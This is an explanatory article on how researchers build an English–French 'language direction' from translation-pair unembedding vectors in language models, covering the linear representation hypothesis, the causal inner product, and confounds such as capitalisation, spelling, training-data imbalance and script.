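# Language identity, script and data imbalance in English–French directions built from translation pairs

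## How is an English–French direction built from translation pairs?

A language direction is a vector, a list of numbers, that researchers compute from a language model's internal states to represent the difference between two languages. To build one for English and French, they take some English words and their French translations, subtract the model's vector for each English word from its vector for the translation, and average the differences. Researchers compare the model's internal states with this direction to see which language a text is in, or add the direction to those states to push the output from one language towards the other. Both uses assume that the average represents the difference in language and that all other differences between the words have cancelled out.

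Building an English–French direction from translation pairs draws on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts, such as the language of a text, its tense or the gender of a person in it, as directions in a vector space. In an early observation behind the hypothesis, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) formally defined the idea and built an English–French direction as one of 27 test cases.

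### From hidden states to the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and each model has a fixed stock of them, its vocabulary. For the text so far, x, the model computes a vector at each of its layers, called a hidden state. Park and colleagues write the hidden state at the last layer as λ(x). The model also stores one vector for every token y that it can output, the unembedding vector γ(y). To choose the next token it takes the dot product of the two, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, and then applies the softmax rule:

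P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The model computes the exponential for every token in the vocabulary and divides each by the total, so the probabilities add up to one.

The example throughout uses "king", "queen" and their French translations, "roi" and "reine". Suppose the vocabulary held only these four words and the text so far was "Il est le" ("He is the"). If the dot products were 3 for "roi", 1 for "king", 1 for "reine" and −1 for "queen", the rule would give "roi" a probability of about 78 per cent, "king" and "reine" between 10 and 11 per cent each, and "queen" a little over 1 per cent. At this last step, only the unembedding vectors distinguish one token from another, so the higher probability of "roi" than "king" after a French text must come from the difference between γ(roi) and γ(king).

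### Concepts defined by pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as "any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation". Gender is one example, and language is another, since a text can be changed from English to French while keeping its meaning. They give each concept two ordered values. English⇒French starts from English, so moving forward along the direction leads towards French and moving backward towards English.

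They then specify the concept by listing counterfactual pairs of outputs. The two outputs in a pair are meant to differ only in that concept, as "king" and "queen" do for male⇒female and "king" and "roi" do for English⇒French. A translation pair can serve as a counterfactual pair because a good translation changes the language and keeps the meaning. The definition also assumes that the value of the concept can be determined from the word alone, which is true of the words above but not of a word such as "table", which is spelled the same in English and French.

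Two concepts are causally separable if each can change while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable because a word exists for every combination: "king" is English and male, "queen" English and female, "roi" French and male, and "reine" French and female. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

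If a model represents English⇒French linearly in the sense of this theory, then γ(roi) − γ(king) and γ(reine) − γ(queen) point the same way. One may be longer than the other, but they may not point in opposite directions. Real words meet the condition only roughly. Park and colleagues give the example of "Queen", which names a monarch, a chess piece and a rock band, while the model has a single vector for the token. They therefore average over n pairs:

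γ̃ = (1/n) Σᵢ [γ(French wordᵢ) − γ(English wordᵢ)]

The direction of the concept, γ̄, is the result scaled to length one. The dot product of a hidden state and the difference for a single pair is the log-odds of the French token against the English one, that is, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

### The causal inner product

Defining "length one" requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual choice is the dot product, but training gives no reason to prefer it. If we stretch and shear the unembedding vectors with an invertible matrix A and apply A⁻ᵀ to the hidden states, every product λ(x)·γ(y) stays the same, and so does every probability. But the angles between the unembedding vectors change. English⇒French could therefore be at a right angle to male⇒female in one model but not in another that produces exactly the same text.

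Park and colleagues add the requirement that causally separable concepts be perpendicular, and they call any inner product that meets it a causal inner product. Finding one directly would require knowing the directions of thousands of concepts, so they instead make an assumption about the vocabulary, where each token counts once. Under this assumption, learning that a randomly drawn token is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They note that in running text, language and gender may well be correlated for reasons unrelated to the concepts themselves.

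From this assumption they derive a family of inner products, and they work with the simplest member:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Here γ and γ′ are the two vectors to compare, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors, which gives the variance along each axis and how far the axes vary together. Using its inverse in the inner product shrinks the directions in which the vocabulary spreads widely and stretches the narrow ones, so that the spread is equal in every direction. For example, in a two-dimensional space with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, where the two axes vary independently, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 4 − 1 = 3, so they form an acute angle. The causal inner product divides the first term by 4, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the vectors are at a right angle.

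The derivation leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and the authors acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing their values. It also assumes that there is a set of mutually separable concepts, one for each dimension. The authors checked empirically whether separable concepts are perpendicular under the formula, using a heatmap of the angles between their 27 concepts.

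Besides these directions built from unembedding vectors, the theory has a counterpart built from hidden states, such as λ("Il est le") − λ("He is the"). Park and colleagues found it difficult to construct pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept, so they calculated the hidden-state version from the unembedding version by multiplying γ̄ by Cov(γ)⁻¹. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the theory covers only the last layer, because the softmax rule applies nowhere else. A language direction averaged from middle-layer hidden states therefore needs separate evidence.

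### The forty-six pairs

The experiment used LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. It has seven billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Meta trained it on two trillion tokens of text, about 90 per cent of them English.

Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the translation pairs, while many of their other concepts used pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs for testing analogies, such as "album" and "albums". They then discarded every pair in which LLaMA-2 splits either word into several tokens, because such a word has no unembedding vector of its own. For instance, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so γ(princess) does not exist. After this filtering, 46 English⇒French pairs remained, including "April" and "avril". The French⇒German and French⇒Spanish lists have 35 pairs each, and the German⇒Spanish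 list has 22.

Park and colleagues built the direction only from the 46 pairs from GPT-4. They used a second source of translations, the *word2word* dictionaries, to select test material. Choe, Park and Kim (2019) extracted these dictionaries automatically from translated film subtitles for 3,564 directed language pairs, with up to ten translations per word. The French-to-English dictionary covers about 92,000 French words and is based on 41.8 million sentences. Park and colleagues kept only entries in which each word is the other's first-ranked translation and both are single tokens, such as "house" and "maison". They then selected Wikipedia passages that break off just before one of these words. In 209 passages the next word is English, and in 231 it is French.

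### The leave-one-out test

Any set of vectors has an average, even if the vectors point in unrelated directions, so Park and colleagues tested whether the 46 differences point in a common direction.

The test for "April" and "avril" averages the differences for the other 45 pairs and scales the result to length one. It then takes the causal inner product of γ(avril) − γ(April) with this scaled average. The resulting number, called the projection, is large and positive if the April–avril difference points the same way as the others, near zero if it is unrelated to them, and negative if it points the opposite way. Repeating the test for each pair gives 46 projections.

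Leaving the tested pair out of the average matters because each difference resembles an average it contributes to, even when the differences have nothing in common. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) calculated the size of this effect in *Analogies minus analogy test*. For N unrelated differences of equal length, the mean cosine with their own average is √(1/N), where a cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The formula gives 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.15 for 46.

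For comparison, Park and colleagues drew 100,000 random pairs of words from the vocabulary and projected their differences on the same direction. These random differences scatter on both sides of zero, and the English–French differences lie clearly to the right of them. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster by Park, Choe and Veitch, illustrates the contrast with countries and capitals, comparing "Paris" minus "France" and "Tokyo" minus "Japan" with random differences such as "chairs" minus "happy" and "volcano" minus "wrote". Of the 27 concepts, Park and colleagues name only one that failed, thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

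In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated the construction on three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, for 28 pairings of eight European languages. They took their English–French word pairs from the word2word dictionary rather than from GPT-4. For Qwen3-4B, English–French again lay well to the right of the random pairs, while Dutch–Swedish, a closely related pair, gave a weaker signal. The finding therefore does not depend on GPT-4's choice of words or on LLaMA-2.

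### What the pairs could have in common

The test shows that the 46 differences share something, since differences between unrelated words would not line up like this by chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The comparison with random pairs does little to identify what they share. Random pairs have no preferred order ("chairs" minus "happy" is as likely as "happy" minus "chairs"), so their projections centre on zero whatever the direction represents. The translation pairs always run from English to French, so any property that regularly changes with that order will shift their projections to the right.

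Fournier and colleagues, whose work Park and colleagues cite as a reason for averaging, had shown how much agreement such an order can produce by itself. They took word vectors from word2vec, an older program, for the pairs in the Bigger Analogy Test Set and measured the mean cosine between the difference vectors of pairs in the same relation. Words drawn at random scored .000. They then kept the first word of each real pair and shuffled the second words, so that "France" might be paired with "Beijing". The scores fell but stayed well above zero, going from .295 to .111 for grammatical endings and from .198 to only .170 for factual relations such as country and capital. Pairs of words from categories that do not belong together reached .260, more than the real factual pairs.

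If all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, every arrow from the first region to the second points in roughly the same direction, whichever capital it ends at. Fournier and colleagues call this offset concentration. They distinguish it from pairing consistency, which requires correctly matched pairs to be more parallel than shuffled ones. Lee and colleagues describe later work by Guo and colleagues that also uses shuffled pairings as its baseline. The English–French histograms compare translation pairs with random pairs, so they cannot separate the two properties.

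The direction is the mean of the 46 differences, which equals the mean of the French vectors minus the mean of the English vectors, so it does not depend on how the words are paired. Matching "king" with "avril" and "April" with "roi" would give the same direction. Correct matching only reduces the scatter of the individual differences around the mean, since γ(avril) − γ(king) contains the difference between a month and a monarch as well as the difference between French and English. Using translations still matters because it puts the same subjects on both sides, so subject matter largely cancels. Averaging also shrinks differences peculiar to single pairs, by a factor of about seven (√46) if they are unrelated to one another, but it does not shrink differences that recur from pair to pair.

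Language has two values here, so a model could reasonably represent it with separate regions for English and French, which makes the shuffling result somewhat less of a problem. But the separation doesn't show which property of the tokens produces it. For example, "April" has a capital letter and "avril" does not. Park and colleagues also tested a lower⇒upper concept, with pairs such as "always" and "Always", and it too passed the leave-one-out test. A list of only month names could therefore pass as English⇒French because of the capital letters, even in a model that had no direction for language.

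Marinov and colleagues call translations approximate counterfactual pairs, a practical proxy for changing only the language. They also argue that the agreement across models and language pairs makes it unlikely that accidents of vocabulary alone produce the pattern. This agreement is evidence against a quirk of one word list, but it is much weaker evidence against differences that come with the languages themselves. French has accents and lower-case months whichever model is used, and most of the models were trained on more English than French text. The two words of a pair may also differ in how the model splits them into tokens and in their exact meaning. The part that the pairs share could therefore be language itself, or it could be everything that regularly differs between an English word and its French translation.

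## What does the difference between two translated words measure?

The difference between the unembedding vectors of "roi" and "king" measures how much more likely the model is to write one word than the other. This follows from the softmax rule. Take any text x, an English token e and its French translation f, and let Z(x) be the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Then:

P(f | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(f)) / Z(x)

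P(e | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(e)) / Z(x)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels Z(x), and taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds:

λ(x)·(γ(f) − γ(e)) = log [P(f | x) / P(e | x)]

In the four-word vocabulary above, the dot products were 3 for "roi" and 1 for "king", so the log-odds are 2. Their probabilities, 78 and 10.5 per cent, therefore have a ratio of about 7.4.

The model's probabilities depend on γ(roi) only through its differences from other unembedding vectors. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector shifts all the dot products for a text equally, and softmax cancels the shift. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that make identical predictions or in none of them, even if the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Parallel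 differences are one such property, but angles are not. Whether "roi" minus "king" is parallel to "avril" minus "April" therefore depends on what the model predicts, not on the coordinates in which it stores its vectors.

### Language odds and word choice

"Roi" can be unlikely because French is unlikely, or because another French word would fit better. The log-odds combine both reasons. For tokens that belong to one language only, which excludes shared ones such as "table", it is possible to separate them. Let P(French | x) be the total probability that the model gives to French tokens, and P(f | French, x) the share of that total that goes to f. Multiplying the two gives P(f | x), and the same holds for English. The log-odds then split into a sum:

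log [P(f | x) / P(e | x)] = log [P(French | x) / P(English | x)] + log [P(f | French, x) / P(e | English, x)]

The first term on the right compares the languages and is the same for every translation pair, while the second compares the choice of word within each language and varies between pairs.

In an invented example, a model gives French tokens a total probability of 0.02 and English tokens 0.98 after an English text, so the language term is −3.89. If "roi" takes the same share of the French total as "king" takes of the English total, the word term is 0 and the log-odds of "roi" against "king" are −3.89. If "avril" takes 0.10 of the French total and "April" takes 0.20 of the English total, the word term is −0.69 and the log-odds of "avril" against "April" are −4.58.

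Suppose a French text reverses the language probabilities and leaves the shares within each language unchanged. The log-odds become +3.89 for "roi" against "king" and +3.20 for "avril" against "April". If the two difference vectors were parallel, the log-odds for "avril" would be the same multiple of the log-odds for "roi" in both texts. The multiple is 1.18 after the English text and 0.82 after the French one, so the vectors cannot be parallel. Differences are exactly parallel only if the word terms are zero or change in proportion to the language term. There is no reason to expect this of ordinary vocabulary, which helps to explain why the 46 differences agree only roughly.

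### When log-odds give parallel differences

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which the differences align. They use a simplified model in which each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, which can be identified from the token without context. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender.

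Applied to language, their first result assumes that the log-odds of a French word against its translation are the same for every pair and in every text that could continue in either language. The dot product of each difference vector with the hidden state of such a text is then this shared value. The difference vectors therefore have the same component in the space these hidden states span, so they are parallel there. The result does not cover the rest of each vector, which affects predictions only when the text already determines the language.

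The assumption holds if all concepts are statistically independent. Jiang and colleagues call it "stringent" for language modelling, and French is not independent of subject matter, since a text about the Assemblée nationale is more likely to be in French than a text about Congress. For dependent concepts they prove a weaker result. If language depends directly on k other concepts, the differences lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions, again after removing the part that the result does not cover. This space is a line for k = 0, at most a plane for k = 1, and can have up to eight dimensions for k = 3. The differences may still be parallel, since 2ᵏ is only an upper limit. But if they spread over several dimensions, their average gives only one direction in that space, and that direction depends on which words are on the list.

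Training can also make differences parallel when the concepts are dependent. When the preceding text makes clear that the next word is French, the model should give "king" a probability close to zero, which requires a very large gap between the dot products. Jiang and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this task with the hidden states held constant. They proved that gradient descent, which reduces a model's errors step by step, turns all the differences for one concept towards the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine between such differences ranged from 0.972 to 0.997. Parallel differences are therefore weak evidence that a concept is independent of others. A model's English–French differences could be parallel even if the French text in its training data tended to cover particular subjects.

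The same paper also compares word directions with directions built from hidden states in LLaMA-2 7B. The hidden-state directions were built from passages in translated books by subtracting the vector for each passage from the vector for its translation. The French–Spanish direction from passages matched the related word directions better than unrelated ones, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The two kinds of direction therefore overlap, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

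### What averaging keeps

Averaging the differences over n pairs also averages their log-odds. Before scaling to length one, the direction γ̃ gives a text this score:

λ(x)·γ̃ = log [P(French | x) / P(English | x)] + (1/n) Σᵢ log [P(fᵢ | French, x) / P(eᵢ | English, x)]

Every pair contains the same language term, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The word terms offset each other only if they differ in sign. Suppose a third invented pair has shares of 0.30 in French and 0.10 in English, which gives a word term of +1.10. The three word terms, 0, −0.69 and +1.10, then average +0.14, so the average score after the English text is −3.76, close to the language term of −3.89. But if every French word had half the share of its English partner, the word terms would average −0.69 however many pairs were used.

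French grammar could produce such a pattern. English has one form, "small", where French has "petit", "petite", "petits" and "petites". The French forms split the probability among them, so a list that contains only "petit" tends to give the French side a smaller share.

A word term that is the same for every text shifts all scores by the same amount. The order of the texts stays the same, but zero no longer marks the point at which the two languages are equally likely. Park and colleagues relied on zero as the dividing line when they used their French–Spanish direction to tell Wikipedia texts apart. If the word term changes with the text, the direction also responds to whatever causes the change, such as the topic. Some word choice normally remains in the score however long the list is, because the score is linear in the hidden state, while the language term sums exponentials over thousands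 of tokens and is generally not linear.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that in the ideal case, where the hidden states in every pair differ by exactly the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly. This is a good reason to average, but if the vector is the sum of a language part and a spelling part, averaging recovers only the sum and can't separate the two.

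In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how far an unwanted difference can dominate a direction. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and grouped the examples into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, while another of equal size took about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. For each concept, they subtracted the mean hidden state over all concepts from the mean for that concept. With the skewed data, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction, which they knew from labels, raised the score to 0.583.

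The experiment did not use matched pairs, and translations would have cancelled much of the topic difference. Xenos and colleagues note that pairing can cancel features that both sides share, but systematic differences in style, formatting or length may remain. One such difference in translation pairs is that the language with more training text is always on the same side, which no choice of words can balance. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's failures mostly involve one of the two answers, a vector built from its successes and failures will capture a preference for an answer, whether or not it captures any reasoning.

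### Where recurring differences come from

Some recurring differences, such as accents and lower-case months, are part of French itself. A larger corpus or a better list of pairs would not remove them, although a researcher could choose words that show fewer of them.

Other differences come from the training corpus. A larger share of English in the corpus can make the model less likely to predict French when the text doesn't indicate which language should follow. Training the same model on mostly French text could reverse this difference, even though the French language would be the same.

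The method adds differences of its own. The single-token filter favours common words, and other words could give a somewhat different direction for the same languages and model. The direction also depends on the source of the pairs, here GPT-4. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), a language model wrote pairs of image-generation prompts that were supposed to differ only in a person's age. The resulting direction also changed apparent gender, which the authors attribute to bias in the pairs.

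These origins can combine. For example, the token filter removes more French words if the corpus contains little French, because a vocabulary built from mostly English text has fewer whole French words. It still helps to separate the origins because each needs a different test. The method can be tested with other words from the same model, the training share with a model trained on a different corpus, and the conventions of French with words that have similar spelling.

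### A broad and a narrow notion of language

Whether the direction represents a single concept or a bundle of features depends partly on what "French" means. Broadly, it covers everything that distinguishes a French text from an English text with the same content, including accents and capitalisation. Narrowly, it means only which language the text is in, apart from the signs by which a reader recognises it, so "Francais" without its cedilla is misspelled but still French.

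If a direction contains only language identity and spelling, it represents one concept in the broad sense, which treats spelling as part of French, and two concepts in the narrow sense. Both descriptions fit the same vector, and no further measurement would decide between them. A contribution from the training share or the token filter is unwanted in either sense, because neither is part of the French language.

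Park and colleagues' theory supports the narrow sense for capital letters. Their lower⇒upper concept can vary independently of language, since "Avril" at the start of a sentence is as French as "avril" in the middle. If an English⇒French direction also tracks capitals, it contains a separate concept by their definition. The case is less clear for spelling as a whole, because translating "king" as "roi" necessarily changes the letters. Marinov and colleagues lean towards the broad sense. They accept that surface conventions can shape the geometry, but do not think this undermines the separability of languages.

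Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation must specify the exact feature, the model, the layer and the data. Their example is a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying whether a piece was black or white, but reached 99 per cent at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had organised the board around the player. A model could likewise organise text around something close to "French", such as a group of related languages or a set of spelling patterns, and a direction labelled English⇒French would still work fairly well.

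### Does the direction leave out correlated concepts?

Park and colleagues claim that directions built from unembedding vectors have an advantage over trained probes. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled texts to find the direction in the hidden states that best separates, say, French from English. If the French training texts were disproportionately about men, the probe could learn to associate mentions of men with French. Park and colleagues write that the unembedding direction "does not incorporate any information about correlated but off-target concepts", and suggest viewing it as an ideal probe.

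The claim holds if the two words in each pair differ only in language. Gender then cancels within a pair such as "king" and "roi", no matter how many French texts are about men. Park and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a linear representation, so the claim follows from the definition. Whether it holds for the 46 actual pairs is a separate question.

Gender shows how it could fail. A word list will usually translate "friend" as "ami" and "small" as "petit", which are masculine forms, while the English words have no gender. If half the pairs contain this shift towards the masculine, the average contains half of it. Park and colleagues found that their male⇒female direction could not be used to tell French texts from Spanish ones, but both languages mark gender, so the test would probably not detect a problem that arises between English and French.

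Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that a single pair of tokens can represent several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring cards in a deck. This is a strong objection to a direction built from one pair. It is weaker when the direction is built from a list of pairs, because "man" and "woman" do not share the change from k to q. A list of translation pairs weakens it less, since some alternative readings recur across pairs. "April" and "avril" can represent a change from English to French, from capital to lower case, or from a language with more training text to one with less, and at least the last of these applies to the whole list.

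Nguyen and Leng propose using the hidden states of contrasting prompts instead, scaling each difference to length one and adding them up. Using prompts removes the need for single-token words, and scaling stops a few long differences from dominating the sum. The method would not remove a property that differs in the same way in every pair of prompts, because scaling changes only the length of a difference, not its direction.

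Correlations would affect the scores even if the pairs were perfectly matched. A text's score is a log-odds, which the model calculates from everything it has learned. If French training texts were disproportionately about men, a model that predicts well would give French somewhat higher odds after an ambiguous text about a man. The correlation would enter the score through the hidden state, even though the direction had no gender component.

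Marinov and colleagues found such an effect between languages. In Qwen3-4B, their Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia texts, although it was built without French or Spanish words. This means that the model's log-odds of Portuguese words over Italian ones differ after French and Spanish texts. They attribute this to shared linguistic structure. A high score on English⇒French could likewise come partly from a text's resemblance to French, so the score alone does not establish that the text is in French.

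## Does the direction encode script and spelling conventions?

English and French both use the Latin alphabet, so pairs like "king" and "roi" differ in spelling conventions but not in script. French puts accents and other marks on letters, as in "déjà" and "français". It writes months, days and languages in lower case, where English capitalizes them, so "April" corresponds to "avril", "Monday" to "lundi" and "English" to "anglais". Some short French words drop their final vowel before a vowel sound (elision), so "le" and "homme" become "l'homme". Typical letter sequences also differ. Many French words end in "-eau" or "-eux", while "th" and "w" usually indicate English.

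Elision happens between words, so it hardly affects a direction built from the unembedding vectors of single words. It can affect a direction averaged from the hidden states of whole passages, because French passages contain many instances of "l'" and "d'". Accents, capitals and letter sequences are part of single words, so they can affect either kind of direction.

### The overlap with capital letters

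The most direct evidence on capitals is the heatmap in which Park and colleagues compared their 27 concepts. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. But lower⇒upper, the capital-letter concept they built from 34 pairs, overlapped with English⇒French, French⇒German and German⇒Spanish, though not with French⇒Spanish.

They tentatively suggest that capitalisation rules are the reason. French and Spanish have similar rules, German capitalises every noun, and English capitalises only proper nouns. French also capitalises names such as "Paris", so it differs from English mainly in how it treats months, days, languages and nationalities.

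The heatmap shows absolute values, which hide whether an overlap is positive or negative. The sign would be a useful check, because the explanation predicts a different one for different language pairs:

| Direction | Example pair | Change of case | Predicted overlap with lower⇒upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| English⇒French | April, avril | capital to lower case | negative |
| French⇒German | ami, Freund | lower case to capital | positive |
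| German⇒Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | capital to lower case | negative |
| French⇒Spanish | année, año | none | near zero |

A positive overlap for English⇒French would count against the explanation. It could arise if both directions reflected token rarity, since "Always" is rarer than "always" and French tokens are rarer than English ones in LLaMA-2's training text.

A few words are enough to produce a visible overlap. Suppose every translation pair contains the same language difference, of length 1, and a share p of the pairs also contains a change from capital to lower case, of length c and perpendicular to the language difference. Ignoring all other differences, the cosine between the average and lower⇒upper is:

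−pc / √(1 + p²c²)

If c is 1 and six of the 46 English–French pairs change case (an invented number), the cosine is −0.13 and case accounts for less than 2 per cent of the direction's squared length. If half the pairs change case, as they might in a list with many German nouns, the cosine is −0.45. The overlap that Park and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a direction that consists mostly of something other than case.

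Even a small overlap affects steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to change the output. When Park and colleagues add the hidden-state version of a direction, the log-odds of "King" against "king" change in proportion to the causal inner product of that direction with γ(King) − γ(king). If English⇒French overlaps negatively with lower⇒upper, adding it should make lower-case words somewhat more likely, including English ones. Park and colleagues illustrate the independence of language and case with French⇒Spanish, which left the odds of "King" against "king" nearly unchanged. But French⇒Spanish is the one language pair that does not overlap with lower⇒upper, so this example does not show that English⇒French is independent of case.

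### Separating case from language

To separate case from language in the pair "April" and "avril", a researcher can add "april" and "Avril", so that each language appears in each case. The language part L and the case part C are then:

L = ½ [γ(avril) − γ(april) + γ(Avril) − γ(April)]

C = ½ [γ(April) − γ(april) + γ(Avril) − γ(avril)]

L is the French form minus the English form with case held fixed, and C is the capitalized form minus the lower-case form with language held fixed. The original difference, γ(avril) − γ(April), equals L − C. The crossed difference, γ(Avril) − γ(april), equals L + C. Averaging the two cancels C, so a researcher could keep month names on the list by including both pairs. Park and colleagues used a similar set of four words, "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", to test gender and case separately.

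In an invented example, the text so far is "Il est né en" ("He was born in"), and the dot products with the hidden state are 6 for "avril", 2 for "Avril", 1 for "April" and −2 for "april". The log-odds of "avril" against "April" are 5. The language part contributes 4.5 of this, and the change to lower case the other 0.5.

A capital letter raises the English word's score by 3 and lowers the French word's by 4. If γ(April) − γ(april) and γ(Avril) − γ(avril) pointed in the same direction, as a linear representation of case requires, the two effects would have the same sign. A model that has learned to write "April" but "avril" may therefore be unable to represent case in the same way for both words. C is then the average of two opposing effects, so its small size is misleading.

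The set also has a practical weakness. In lower case, "april" is the Dutch, Danish and Swedish name of the month, so its vector may not represent a misspelled English word. All four words must also be single tokens. An easier correction is to take the case direction c from ordinary words such as "always" and "Always", scale it to length one and subtract its share from the language direction:

γ̄ − ⟨γ̄, c⟩ c

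This makes the language direction perpendicular to lower⇒upper. It does not remove accents or letter sequences, which would need directions of their own.

### Changing the script within one language

Some languages are written in more than one script, so researchers can change the script without changing the language. Hindi speakers use both Devanagari, the traditional script, and Latin letters, and many people also type Arabic in Latin letters. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used Hindi and Arabic to look for a script direction in four open models from the Llama and Aya families.

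They took 900 sentences in each language from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel translations, and paired each sentence in its native script with a romanised version (in Latin letters). At every layer they averaged the hidden states for each script, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one. Researchers build language directions from parallel texts in much the same way, but here both sides are in the same language. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier could barely tell the two scripts apart in the early layers but was almost perfect in the later ones.

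The researchers then added the direction at every layer while the model answered 70 new prompts. At moderate strength, this switched the script of most answers, from native to Latin and from Latin to native. For instance, when asked in Devanagari about managing time, the model answered in Hindi written in Latin letters. A model can therefore change script while still writing the same language. An English–French direction should contain little of this difference, because both sides of every pair are in Latin script.

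To test whether the direction was specific to Hindi and Arabic, Gurgurov and colleagues averaged the vectors for the two languages and applied the average to nine other languages with non-Latin scripts and nine with Latin script. In most cases, the native-to-Latin direction turned Cyrillic, Greek, Thai, Chinese and other scripts into Latin letters. The opposite direction produced different scripts for different languages. Polish sometimes shifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic script. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes a coarse contrast between Latin and non-Latin scripts.

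Arabic supplied half of the vector, which may be why French moved towards Arabic script, but this does not explain the result for Polish and Cyrillic. In this test the researchers identified scripts from the characters alone, so the results do not show whether the model was writing French in Arabic letters or had switched to Arabic.

Latin and non-Latin output also depend on different parts of the model. Gurgurov and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on romanised Hindi and replaced the output of selected heads with values from the same text in Devanagari. Replacing five heads at every token switched the answer to Devanagari for all 70 prompts. Replacing them only at the first token did so for 36 per cent, and replacing random sets of five heads never did. In the reverse direction,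 replacing the same five heads switched 77 per cent of answers to Latin script. When they set the ten strongest heads to zero, 20 per cent of the answers to Devanagari prompts changed to Latin script, but none changed the other way. They infer that a small group of heads produces non-Latin script, while Latin script is the default and depends on many weak contributions.

If Latin script is the default, the heads that select a non-Latin script have little effect on the choice between English and French, which both use Latin script. An English–Russian or English–Hindi direction combines a change of language with a change of script, so evidence about such pairs needs further testing before it can be applied to English–French. The script direction is also confounded, because romanised Hindi and Hindi in Devanagari differ in how the model splits them into tokens and in how much training text the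 model has seen.

A speech model provides a stricter test, because the recording fixes the language and the words. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, used ten Serbian recordings to build a Cyrillic-to-Latin direction in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They added it while Whisper transcribed other languages, then scored each transcript by its character-level similarity to a standard romanisation, with 100 per cent for an exact match. Hindi reached 69 per cent and Russian 67 per cent, though neither language was used to build the direction. The opposite direction made Whisper write Italian in Cyrillic, with a similarity of 43 per cent. People hardly ever write Italian in Cyrillic, so memorised examples are an unlikely explanation. Whisper's decoder works much like a language model, but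 these results concern transcription, where the audio determines the language, whereas a text model has to choose it.

### Does language identity survive a change of script?

A model can have a separate script direction and still tie its representation of a language to one script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that respond mainly to one language, separately for text in its native script and for the same sentences in Latin letters. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was near zero. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the sets much less. The pattern also held for sparse features, which a second network extracts from the model's activity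 and which are often easier to interpret than neurons.

Some of these neurons also influence the output. When Verma and colleagues took the neurons that respond to Hindi only in Devanagari, its native script, and set them to their average values for English, the model switched to fluent English. This suggests that what keeps a model writing Hindi is partly specific to that script.

The results for Serbian are different. Serbian speakers use Latin and Cyrillic interchangeably, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without changing any words. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the sparse features that 30 Serbian sentences activate in each script, using five of Google's Gemma models. The features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The same-sentence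 similarity rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Rewording a sentence changed the features slightly more than changing its script did. Karne prefers Serbian to the better-known comparison of Hindi and Urdu because those two also differ in vocabulary and no exact rule converts one script into the other.

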